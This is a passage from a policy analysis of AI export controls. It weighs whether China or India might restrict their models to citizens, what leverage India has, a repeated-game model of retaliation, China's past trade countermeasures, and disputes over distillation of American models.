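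She also warns that leaders could fixate on the idea that technology is leaking away. Even then, she imagines them keeping the weights in China while foreign companies continue to use hosted models. Of her scenarios, only a major security incident seems likely to threaten foreign access to hosted models too.

Two other contributors to the DigiChina collection discuss what might drive further limits. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem when China's models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are near the frontier. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it is unclear whether talk of export controls comes from worry about unsafe AI or about losing know-how. The motive matters because worry about unsafe AI should lead to tests that apply to Chinese and foreign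 users alike, while worry about losing know-how should lead to rules about foreigners.

Others expect openness to last because foreign demand is growing. Gordon quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who predicted that the US order would help Chinese open models spread, and Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who expected companies and governments to look at alternatives to American models. Shares in Z.ai rose more than 30% on the first trading day after the order, although the company had also just released GLM-5.2. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said Beijing could also benefit if cheap Chinese models turned the best American ones into expensive niche products.

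That demand could weaken. Roger Sheng of the research firm Gartner, whom 陈 quotes, attributes the Chinese models' success on OpenRouter to their low cost and says American developers are trying to cut their own costs. The United States might also drive American companies away from Chinese models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on foreign models built with stolen American technology. If American customers left for either reason, China would lose less by closing its models.

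None of these analysts forecasts a rule based on the user's citizenship. They disagree mainly about how freely China will keep publishing weights.

### Whether China is open only because it is behind

Some people argue, plausibly, that China gives its models away only while it is behind. A developer with the second-best model may not be able to charge much for it, so it gives the model away to win users and undercut its rivals. If it had the best model, it could charge a high price, and publishing the weights would hand its methods to competitors.

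Chinese companies have not followed this pattern consistently. Several kept their best models closed even when those models were well behind American ones. Alibaba published many Qwen models but sold Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025, only as a hosted service. ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed, and Baidu has not published ERNIE 5.0. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 when it was the strongest Chinese model and ranked third in the world.

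Baidu's history supports the argument better. Its chief executive, Robin Li, insisted in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. In 2025, after DeepSeek's free models drew much of the attention in China, Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, but it later kept the larger ERNIE 5.0 closed. A company's position among its Chinese competitors may therefore matter as much as the country's position against the United States. Companies with large cloud businesses, such as Alibaba, can also make money from a closed model more easily than a startup that needs to become known.

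If China took the lead in AI, its companies would probably close more of their models. Foreigners would pay more for the best model, and Schaefer notes that rising training costs already give Chinese firms a reason to keep their models private. But a company that closes its weights to make money wants as many paying customers as possible, including foreign ones. OpenAI and Anthropic work this way, and Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max to customers abroad. On commercial grounds alone, a lead would move China towards the American business model rather than a citizens-only rule.

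If a Chinese model could find serious flaws that no American model could, the government might see that lead as a reason to keep foreigners away from the model. Officials could also no longer assume that rival governments had something better. Even so, they would probably give the model to a list of trusted Chinese institutions before offering it to 1.4 billion citizens, which would exclude most Chinese people as well as nearly all foreigners.

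### Signs of a move towards a citizens-only rule

The clearest early sign would be an end to the exemption for hosted access. The final export catalogue could drop the exemption, or MOFCOM could put an AI service on a control list under the stricter Export Control Law. A limit on supply to "foreign individuals", with an exception for Chinese citizens abroad, would be very close to a citizens-only rule, while a limit on use from "outside China" would depend only on the user's location.

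The government would also need providers to know which users are citizens. It might order AI companies to record whether each user registered with a Chinese identity card or a foreign passport, or to get that information from the state's online identity service. China already requires real names for many online services, so a general order to identify users would be weak evidence that it planned a citizens-only rule. An order to distinguish foreigners from citizens would be much stronger evidence, especially if it covered foreigners living in China.

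Another possible sign would be MOFCOM requiring a licence before a foreign employee in China could work on an unpublished model. Chinese laboratories seem to employ few foreigners, so this would burden them far less than the same rule burdens American ones. The government might well try it before restricting customers.

Some events would be easy to misread. If Moonshot stopped publishing its best models, it might just want more revenue. If MOFCOM were slow to license weights, it might be short of staff. More travel bans would tighten control over Chinese researchers without affecting foreign users. Observers could learn more by checking whether a customer in Delhi or São Paulo can still open an account and use the newest Chinese model on its release day.

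## What India could restrict and what it would gain

An Indian citizens-only rule would put very little pressure on the United States today, because few Americans use Indian models and anyone can download the best-known ones. India matters to American AI companies mainly as a customer. After the June order, Indian officials asked Washington for reliable access and called for more AI development in India. None of them seems to have proposed keeping Indian models from foreigners.

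### The models India could withhold

Many of India's new models come from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) that gives developers access to computing power and other support. According to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), 12 startups are developing 20 models under the mission. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) counts 12 large language models and eight small ones. Sarvam and BharatGen have each released several models, and other teams have released a video generator and some small scientific and language models. Several more companies planned to release theirs within 15 months.

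Some Indian AI systems already have many users in India. Madgula (2026) notes in *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* that an Indian model family called Hanooman powers the assistant of the national railway's ticketing service and handles millions of queries a day. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, has built translation models for all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and its work feeds the government's public translation service. Indians would miss these systems badly, but few Americans need the services they provide.

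India's general-purpose models are far behind the frontier. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave Sarvam's larger model 18 points on its general index. Among open models of similar size, the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air scored 23 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 33. Both came out in the summer of 2025, so Sarvam was at least eight months behind other small open models, which were well behind the best closed ones. On a hard test of coding and terminal use, Sarvam's model scored 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%, although Sarvam's did better on some other agent tasks. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so the 18 is not comparable with the scores it gave American and Chinese models later in the year.

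Sarvam released an improved version in November. That month an unnamed official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models. The figure is hard to interpret without a named benchmark. A model can score 80% as well as a frontier model on school-level questions and still fail at most of the difficult work people buy frontier models to do.

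The bigger obstacle to a citizens-only rule is that Sarvam AI has made its models' weights public. It released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them, and it distributes them through Hugging Face and AIKosh, the portal of the government's IndiaAI Mission. The government is therefore helping to give away models that it would have to keep in the country under a citizens-only rule.

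Published figures on foreign use of Indian models are hard to find. None of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter in late November was Indian, which suggests that foreign developers do not depend on Indian models.

### How India reacted to the June order

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services had announced it would train 50,000 employees on Claude and set up a business unit for Anthropic's products. The Next Web described that deal as in limbo after the shutdown.

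The immediate damage was probably smaller than this suggests. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few Indian companies could have built much on it, and the other Claude models kept working. Executives were worried that it could happen again. Vijay Rayapati, who runs the software company Atomicwork, pointed to Indian firms whose teams in several countries all rely on American AI.

Businesspeople proposed different remedies. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, wanted a national AI fund of ₹500 billion (roughly $5 billion) a year, over four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones, instead of American systems that Washington can switch off. Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed Venture Partners thought money mattered less than talent and access to computing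 power. All three were discussing how Indians could get good AI, and none of their proposals would deny it to anyone else.

Officials took the same approach. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, said the order showed that India had to become self-reliant (PSU Watch, *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*), but he admitted that India lacks its own chips. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, focused on access. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," he said in ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

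Investors were putting money into Indian models too. Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) reported on 16 June that Sarvam had raised $300 million, half of it from the Indian technology company HCLTech. Outlook Business's coverage of the order had described the funding talks as already advanced, so the order probably did not cause the investment.

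By November, the government was considering restricting foreign models rather than foreign users. Officials told Business Standard that they might ask critical central and state departments to avoid frontier models from non-Indian companies completely, mentioning defence and aerospace in particular. Such a rule would not stop foreigners from using Indian models such as Sarvam's.

### Whether Indian export law covers AI models

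India's list of controlled exports is called SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Act of 1992. Parliament added a chapter to the Act in 2010 on the export of "specified goods, services and technology", according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *NCSTC 2025 Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System*.

Because the Indian Act covers services, India could try to control a hosted model as a service, whereas the US government had trouble explaining why answering a foreigner's prompt was an export of technology. The Act also counts a service supplied inside India to a consumer from another country as an export. That would probably cover a German who uses Sarvam's API from a hotel in Bengaluru, but it is less clear that it would cover a German who has lived in the city for ten years.

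The current list is a poor fit for chatbots. It grew out of efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and military goods, and its categories include nuclear materials, toxins, rockets and munitions. In September 2025 the government filled Category 7, which it had reserved for new technologies. The law firm Trilegal says the category focuses on advanced chips, quantum systems, electronics that work at very low temperatures, equipment for making and testing chips, and related software and know-how. A general-purpose language model does not obviously belong in any of these categories. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that export lists apply to items that meet specific technical specifications. A model that answers farmers' questions in Marathi almost certainly would not meet one, though an AI system built to design a controlled rocket part might.

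Published weights have another defence against export controls. The Ministry of External Affairs' *SCOMET List 2025* (2025) excludes software "in the public domain", which in export law usually means software that people can pass on freely, even if it is copyrighted. The exclusion should therefore cover the models Sarvam has released under Apache 2.0.

India also has a catch-all rule for unlisted items. According to the tax and trade site TaxTMI, an exporter may need permission if it knows, or has reason to believe, that an item could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The rule could stop a company from adapting a model for a foreign weapons laboratory, but it does not provide a basis for excluding every foreigner from a general chatbot.

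The government could add AI models to the list by notification, as it did with the new technologies in 2025, but enforcing the change would be harder. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Indian regulators have traditionally concentrated on physical shipments, which customs officers can stop at the border. They have less practice with transfers over the internet, and a citizens-only rule would apply almost entirely to those.

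### Funding conditions and blocking powers

The government could restrict the models it pays for through contracts instead of export law. In return for cheap computing time, it could require a developer to keep the weights of its next model private, or to get approval before a foreign company bought it. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that a company with public support must remain accountable for the technology it was expected to develop. They blame Sarvam's decision to sell access to Chinese models more on India's wider AI policy than on the company. The government could include funding conditions in its next round of agreements, but they would not affect developers that take no public money.

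India can also block foreign services under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the government order blocks on grounds such as national security and public order. The government used this power in June 2020 to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, two weeks after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on the border. It could try to block Claude or ChatGPT the same way if it could link them to one of those grounds. Retaliation is not one of them, but officials could argue that relying on a service a foreign government can cut off endangers security.

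### What an Indian citizens-only rule would do

Suppose the US government issued another order like the one in June, and India responded by limiting its hosted models to Indian citizens and barring its developers from publishing new weights.

Many of the Americans who lost access would be people of Indian origin. An engineer from Chennai who had become an American citizen would lose access even if she held an Overseas Citizen of India card, which lets holders live and work in India but does not make them Indian citizens.

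India's neighbours would probably lose more than Americans would. The 22 languages that Indian developers try to cover include Bengali, the main language of Bangladesh, Tamil, which millions of Sri Lankans speak, and Nepali. These countries' governments had nothing to do with the American order and might reasonably ask why India was punishing them for it.

The rule would also hurt Indian exporters and the AI companies it is meant to help. For example, a software company in Pune might use Sarvam's models to run a telephone assistant for an insurer in London. Most of the callers would be British, so if the rule counted callers as users, the company could no longer serve them with an Indian model. It would probably keep the contract by switching to a Chinese or American open model, and Sarvam would lose a paying customer.

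Most foreigners could replace an Indian model easily. They could keep running the Sarvam models already on Hugging Face, or switch to gpt-oss-120B, Google's Gemma or one of many Chinese models. Some would pay more, because Sarvam charges only ₹25 (about a quarter of a US dollar) per million output tokens for its latest model, as Kanchwala reported in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Quality would probably fall most in Indian languages. Sarvam says its models beat much larger ones on tests in those languages, although it has an obvious interest in saying so.

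None of this would give Washington much reason to withdraw its order, and the United States could respond in ways that would hurt India far more. Sarvam used more than 4,096 NVIDIA H100 chips for training, according to NVIDIA. *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand. India was not included. The stated reason was the risk that chips would be diverted to other countries, not retaliation, but an Indian government that started a dispute over AI access would have to consider whether India might be added.

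### India's stronger means of pressure

**Procurement.** If India adopted the proposal to keep foreign models out of critical departments, American companies would lose contracts, but foreign users would not lose access to anything. The government could introduce the restriction gradually, starting with work that Indian models already do well, such as translation. The quality of harder work would fall. A defence agency that stopped using a frontier model to find flaws in its own software, for example, might become less secure.

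India could threaten to block American AI services. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Indian revenue had doubled since October 2025, so American companies would take the threat seriously. But a block would also hurt Indian programmers who compete for foreign clients. After the TikTok ban, Indians could move to similar video services from Instagram and YouTube, but the closest substitutes for American AI would be Chinese.

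Those substitutes already run on computers in India. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes Token Factory, a service that Sarvam launched in November to sell access to several open-weight models through one API. The service offers DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3 alongside Sarvam's own model. Beijing could not switch off these copies, although it could stop Chinese developers from publishing the next versions. This makes an Indian threat to give up American AI more believable than it would have been in June.

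However, the threat would be awkward to carry out. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reported that the launch caused an online backlash in India because Sarvam is the best-known symbol of the country's effort to build its own AI. In the same week, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Selling access to Chinese models is partly consistent with that warning, since a foreign government would find it much harder to withdraw a model running on Indian computers. But India would still depend on foreigners to develop the model.

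**Data-centre sites.** In October 2025 Google announced that it would invest $15 billion over five years in a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam. Projects like this need land, electricity and favourable tax treatment. In return, India could ask for commitments such as notice to Indian customers before they lose a service. An American company cannot promise to disobey its own government, but it could promise to apply for an export licence on its customers' behalf and to help them move to another model.

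**Data.** Indian law lets the government restrict transfers of personal data to named countries, which could make it harder for American developers to collect speech and text from Indian users. The effect would be limited because a lot of the material is already public. For example, AI4Bharat has released large open datasets in Indian languages.

**Engineers.** Many Indians work at American AI companies, but India would have great difficulty making them return. It could hardly copy China's travel limits, because Indian courts treat the right to travel abroad as part of the constitutional right to personal liberty. Better pay and more computing power in Bengaluru would probably do more to bring engineers back.

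### Negotiating for access

Indian officials have so far preferred negotiation to retaliation. In late June they discussed access to frontier models with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. ANI reported that Helberg described a gradual release of new models to trusted partners, while the Indian side asked for assurances against sudden cut-offs. Commerce lifted the June order on the day of that report, but it did so worldwide, so India's diplomacy may not have influenced the decision.

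India and the United States already have technology agreements. In February 2025, Donald Trump and Narendra Modi announced the TRUST initiative, under which their governments would plan how to finance and build American AI infrastructure in India. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in February 2026, but neither agreement protected Indian users four months later.

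In early June, India also joined a small group of countries with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to an NDTV Profit report cited by The Wire. Within days, the order barred foreigners from using its successor, Mythos 5. Permission to use one model is therefore of little use unless it extends to later ones.

The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, has suggested a more lasting arrangement, a Trusted AI Corridor that would give Indians access to American models if they met agreed security conditions (TechRepublic, *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*, 2026). It remains a proposal. A useful version might name the Indian banks, hospitals and agencies that could keep using a restricted model, much as Lutnick's letter of 26 June named about a hundred organisations. It would also need a notice period and some protection for Indian employees of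 American laboratories.

An agreement should also cover open weights, because Indian companies use them so much. The Carnegie Endowment raised this issue in 2024, when a bill in Congress would have made it easier to control exports of AI models without exempting open ones. Carnegie suggested discussing it in the regular US–India dialogue on strategic trade, which would be a natural place to discuss hosted access too.

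In return for negotiated access, the United States would probably want India to stop restricted models from reaching China, and might ask it to use fewer Chinese models. In a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, Bhandari argues that American export controls increasingly aim to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, and that this is hard to reconcile with India's wish to develop its own technology and deal with many countries. An Indian citizens-only rule would face the same objection, because it would copy the American approach and give other countries a reason to distrust Indian technology.

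### The case for an Indian rule

The best argument for restriction today is that Indian taxpayers are paying for models that foreigners, including American cloud companies, can use or resell without paying for them. A citizens-only rule for future models would stop this, but it would also stop Sarvam from earning money abroad. If the aim is to recover public money, India would do better to keep the weights private and charge foreigners for hosted access.

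A more serious reason is to prepare. If Indian developers eventually build a model with dangerous cyber abilities, the government will need to have the power to stop them from publishing its weights before they release it. It could write a rule now that applied only above a high threshold of capability or computing, as China has done in its draft. Such a rule would place almost no burden on Indian developers until one of them reached the threshold.

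That could take a while. The computing threshold in the Chinese draft is 10^26 training operations. If each of the 4,096 H100 chips that Sarvam used can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is a fairly typical rate, the time needed to reach the threshold is

10^26 ÷ (4,096 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.1 × 10^7 seconds,

or nearly two years of continuous training. The IndiaAI Mission as a whole has deployed about 38,000 chips, according to The Next Web. If they were all as fast as an H100 and worked together on one model, they could reach the threshold in about 11 weeks. In practice they belong to several providers and serve many projects. The strongest American models have probably passed this threshold by a wide margin, so reaching it would not put India at the frontier.

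India is also limited by money. Investors valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion in April, while Anthropic was worth about $1.8 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Sarvam's planned model of more than a trillion parameters will be a good test of how quickly India can close the gap. If it is much stronger than expected, the government could keep the model's weights private and give the most dangerous abilities only to vetted users, without checking the citizenship of everyone who uses it.

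## How one state's restriction leads others to respond

If the United States closed its best models to foreigners again, the governments it excluded could adopt a matching rule, retaliate with something other than AI, keep their own models open to attract the excluded users, or build better models at home. Most would probably combine several of these.

A country that responds with a matching rule loses foreign customers, and it hurts the restricting state only if people there use its models. It can instead retaliate by restricting a product that the other side badly needs, such as a mineral. A country that keeps its models open to foreigners can profit at once, because a software company in São Paulo that loses an American model may start paying for a Chinese one. Domestic models take years and a lot of money to build, so they put little immediate pressure on the restricting state, but that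 state may never win back the customers who switch to them.

### A simple repeated game

The prospect of a response will deter a state from closing its models only if the state would lose more from the response than it would gain from closing them. A repeated game, in which the same two states make decisions over many periods, makes this comparison exact.

Suppose closing brings a state a net gain of g in each period, where g is the value of keeping a capability from its rival minus what the state loses by giving up foreign users. From the next period on, the rival's response makes the state lose r per period. The state gives each period d times the weight of the one before, where d is a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a loss in the next period counts 0.9 times as much as the same loss today, and a loss two periods from now counts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as much.

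If the state closes its models permanently, its total gain is

g + d(g − r) + d²(g − r) + … = (g − dr) ÷ (1 − d).

If it keeps them open, it gains and loses nothing. Closing therefore does not pay if g is less than d times r.

When g = 3 and d = 0.9, the state breaks even if the rival's response lowers the state's payoff by about 3.3 per period (r ≈ 3.3). If r is 4, d times r is 3.6, which is more than g. Closing the model would leave the state 6 worse off in total, so it keeps the model open. If r is 1, d times r is 0.9, and the state gains 21 in total by closing.

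The threat of a response deters less when the closing state is impatient or the response is slow. With r = 4, a state that gives the next period a weight d below 0.75 will close anyway, which might describe a government that expects to lose office soon. A response that starts after k periods deters closing only if g is less than d^k × r. With r = 4 and d = 0.9, that product is 3.6 after one period, 3.24 after two and 2.92 after three, so with g = 3, a three-period delay makes closing worthwhile. A government can announce a limit on mineral exports in days, but it may need much longer to set up the citizenship checks for a matching rule.

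### Why a Chinese threat to match would be weak

American companies use Chinese models heavily because they are cheap, so they would lose something if China closed them. But they could keep running the open-weight models they already have. A Chinese rule would not make Kimi K3 work any worse, and the loss would grow only as newer models overtook it, which makes closing the models a delayed response in the game.

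The US government might not even object to losing Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has talked about sanctions on them, and an administration that wants American companies to stop using them would hardly change its policy because Beijing had withdrawn them. For such an administration, r could be negative, and China's threat to withdraw its models would then give the US a reason to close.

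A matching rule would also hurt China. Suppose China lost 2 per period from it and the United States lost only 1. With g = 3, the United States would stay closed whatever China did, and China would lose 2 per period without changing that. American officials could work this out in advance and ignore the threat. Kendra Schaefer said on a July podcast from Trivium China that China would give up the most momentum it had ever gained if it permanently banned exports of open models.

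Beijing might still match an American restriction to build a reputation for answering every one. It might also close its models for its own reasons, such as fear of cyberattacks, in which case an American promise to stay open would not change that decision. China's threat to retaliate would be stronger if it took the lead in some capability or if American companies came to depend on new Chinese releases. India's threat would be weaker, since few Americans use Indian models.

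A state may also lose more than it gains by closing access, even if no other state responds. In June, Anthropic could not identify its American users, so the order deprived the United States of one of its own best models. Washington reversed the order after 18 days, although no other state had adopted a matching rule.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, each state is a single player with one aim. In practice, a trade ministry may want foreign customers while a security agency wants secrecy, and the result may depend on which has the leader's attention at the time. The game also has only two players, so it leaves out companies elsewhere, such as in Brazil or France, that move their business to whichever country stays open.

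It assumes that each side understands the other's motives. In June American officials were responding to a jailbreak, but a government that read only about the ban on foreigners could have taken it for a new policy of keeping the best AI for Americans. That government might then have prepared for a long dispute, although the order lasted less than three weeks.

The values of g and r also change. The gain from closing falls as the rival builds a substitute, and closing gives the rival a reason to build one faster. But a government that believes a model could help someone cause a catastrophe will put g so high that no plausible response could deter it. Other governments might agree. If an American restriction kept a dangerous hacking tool away from criminals everywhere, China would benefit and would have no reason to retaliate.

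### How China has responded since 2025

| First move | China's response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025: the US announces a 34% tariff on Chinese goods | 4 April: a 34% tariff on American goods | Matching |
| 12 September 2025: the US restricts exports to 23 more Chinese companies | 13 September: investigations into American analog chips and US chip policy | Something else |
| 29 September 2025: the US extends its restrictions to companies that listed firms own | 9 October: controls on rare earths, with a similar ownership rule | Something else, in a matching legal form |
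| July 2026: China responds to EU sanctions on 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities | 24 July: restrictions on exports to 14 EU entities | Matching |
| November 2026: the US limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | 17 November: a threat of countermeasures | Threat |

The 2025 dates come from a timeline by Cui Fan, a Beijing trade professor who advises the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. The tariffs show how matching can escalate. Washington raised its tariffs by another 91 percentage points, and Beijing matched the increases. In May 2025, both sides agreed in Geneva to cancel these increases.

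#### Rare earths and the ownership rule

The US rule of 29 September 2025 extended restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by firms on certain American restriction lists. A subsidiary 60% owned by a listed Chinese company, for example, now faced the same restrictions as its parent without appearing on a list. Cui estimates that the number of restricted Chinese companies rose from just over 1,100 to many thousands.

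Ten days later MOFCOM announced controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, electronics and weapons. The controls also applied to some goods made outside China, including those in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. A German company selling a €1,000 magnet assembly abroad could have needed a Chinese licence if the assembly contained €1 of those rare earths.

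MOFCOM copied the form of the American rule but applied it to a product the United States depended on China to supply. President Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software", as Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reported. After talks in Kuala Lumpur, each government suspended its new rules for about a year. In November 2026 both extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

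This fits the case in which r is large and the response comes quickly. But the American rule may not have caused the whole Chinese package. MOFCOM also cited the risk of rare earths being diverted to other users, and officials could hardly have drafted such detailed controls from scratch in ten days. They had probably prepared them earlier and waited for a suitable moment.

The truce left some earlier restrictions in place. The law firm Pillsbury noted that China kept its April 2025 controls on seven rare earths and its ban on dual-use exports to American military users. The suspended rules also have not been repealed, so either government can reinstate them faster than it could write new ones.

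The United States has also used unrelated goods as pressure. In May 2025 it restricted exports of ethane, chip-design software and aircraft technology to China, reportedly because it thought Beijing was too slow to resume rare earth exports. The two sides met in London that June, and Cui thinks the talks were probably the first in which Washington responded at all to Chinese complaints about US export controls. If he is right, Beijing learned that it could get Washington to negotiate by withholding minerals, after years of protest had failed.

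#### Fourteen European entities

On 24 July 2026 China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to 14 entities in the European Union, after the EU put 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities on its sanctions list. CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* says the ministry described the ban as reciprocal. The European entities include defence companies, universities and makers of chips and drones. Companies outside China may not pass Chinese dual-use goods to them either, though a Chinese exporter can apply for approval in special circumstances.

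This is the closest recent example of China matching another state's restriction, down to the number of entities. But China gave up only some sales to 14 customers, whereas a citizens-only rule on AI would cut Chinese developers off from nearly all their foreign users. China's willingness to match a sanctions list is therefore poor evidence that it would match a nationality rule.

#### The November 2026 chip rule

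The US rule on remote access to chips tested the truce. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Two days earlier, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported a promise by China's commerce ministry to take countermeasures if the United States persisted.

On 24 November, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), MOFCOM extended its pause on restricting gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027. Restricting those exports would have been the most obvious countermeasure. MOFCOM can still threaten to let that pause, or the one on rare earths, expire. Beijing may have valued a wider trade deal more than an immediate response.

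These cases suggest that China would be more likely to respond to another American order like the one in June 2026 by restricting minerals or named companies than by checking the citizenship of people using its chatbots. China had little reason to retaliate against the June order, because Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China or companies under Chinese control.

### Whether the June order caused China's October draft

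The timing suggests a connection between the June order and China's draft export controls. Chinese officials began their talks with AI companies at about the time of the order and published the draft four months later. In PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said the draft could be seen as a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies. However, he was describing a general trend, not the June order in particular.

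China had been tightening control of its technology well before June. In October 2025 MOFCOM brought rare earth technology under rules that can treat giving it to a foreigner inside China as an export. The Manus sale alarmed regulators that December, and the travel limits on AI specialists were in place by May 2026. Cui points out that the government's 2025 legislative plan had already listed its regulations on technology trade for possible revision. Work on the AI entries may have begun before the order too.

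MOFCOM said the draft was part of its routine management of technology trade and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The ministry would have reason to say this even if it were retaliating, but the draft's contents support the claim. Seventeen of its 40 technologies concern solar power and biomedicine, which have nothing to do with Claude. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explain the draft more simply, saying that China now has much more advanced technology of its own to protect.

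The draft would also be a strange reply to the June order because it exempts hosted access, the main thing the order restricted, and does not single out Americans. If Beijing had wanted to retaliate in kind, it could have started by restricting American users of Chinese apps.

The abilities of Anthropic's models may have influenced Beijing more than the order did. AsiaOne reported that models like Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how AI could make cyberattacks more powerful, and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. Some partners had access to a preview of Mythos two months before the order. The same abilities could therefore have led both governments to impose controls, without either copying the other.

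The June order probably did not start the work on the draft, though it may have helped some officials win an argument for stricter rules. The case for retaliation would be stronger if dated drafts or minutes showed that MOFCOM added the AI entries after 12 June. Timing alone can mislead. For example, MOFCOM issued a notice on 24 June, only 12 days after the order, but its purpose was to enforce existing controls on minerals. It asked the public to report illegal transfers of mineral technology, including through jobs and joint research.

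It is also unclear whether the next American step, the chip rule, was a response to the Chinese draft. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, warned in October that Washington might soon retaliate for the draft, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), and the rule followed a month later. But Morrison Foerster connects its timing to worries about chips being diverted to China and to an expected increase in congressional scrutiny, neither of which depended on the Chinese draft.

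### The dispute over distillation

American companies complain that Chinese developers use distillation to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach through ordinary use. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts, such as similar questions or shared payment methods.

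The complaint gives the United States a reason to restrict hosted access to its models as well as their weights. If Chinese developers could no longer get answers from the best American models, they would have to generate more training data themselves, which would cost more. How much this would slow them depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation, which outsiders cannot measure well. The United States would gain a lot from restricting access if that share is large, but if it is small, American companies would lose their foreign customers while Chinese models kept improving at nearly the same pace.

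A citizenship test would not stop distillation completely. The accounts Anthropic described had already evaded its ban on Chinese users, and a developer could pay Americans to collect a model's answers. Providers can instead limit unusual traffic and close suspicious accounts, which does not exclude ordinary foreign users such as a teacher in Nairobi.

The dispute is also about whether distillation is theft. Developers everywhere use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the provider's terms of service, but that does not automatically make it a crime or a reason for sanctions. When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, Schaefer took him to mean that officials were looking for grounds to act against Chinese models and hoped distillation would provide them. He could also have been sincerely worried about copying.

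Chinese regulators have a similar worry about foreign companies. Schaefer says the regulators do not know what technology those companies could extract from Chinese open-weight models. A foreign developer that has downloaded Kimi K3 can study and modify the model directly, without needing thousands of false accounts.

### American limits on Chinese models

The United States can also restrict the Chinese models that Americans use. The measures officials have discussed would work differently:

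- Putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it. It does not ban Americans from using the company's products. Zhipu AI has been on the list since January 2025, and the American company Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate an attack in July 2026.
- Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to do business with the developer. An American could no longer pay for Moonshot's API. It is less clear what would happen to a free copy of Kimi K3 already running on a computer in Ohio, because the owner doesn't need to deal with Moonshot to keep using it.

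Schaefer compares a possible ban on Chinese AI models with the 2024 US ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of security software. The Kaspersky ban worked because no other Russian software company had a product that Americans were eager to buy. She doubts that a ban would work against China, since companies that lost one cheap Chinese model would look for another. Some people have suggested that the government could create enough legal uncertainty to frighten large companies away, without a formal ban. She is sceptical of this too, because American developers offer few cheap models that customers can control themselves.

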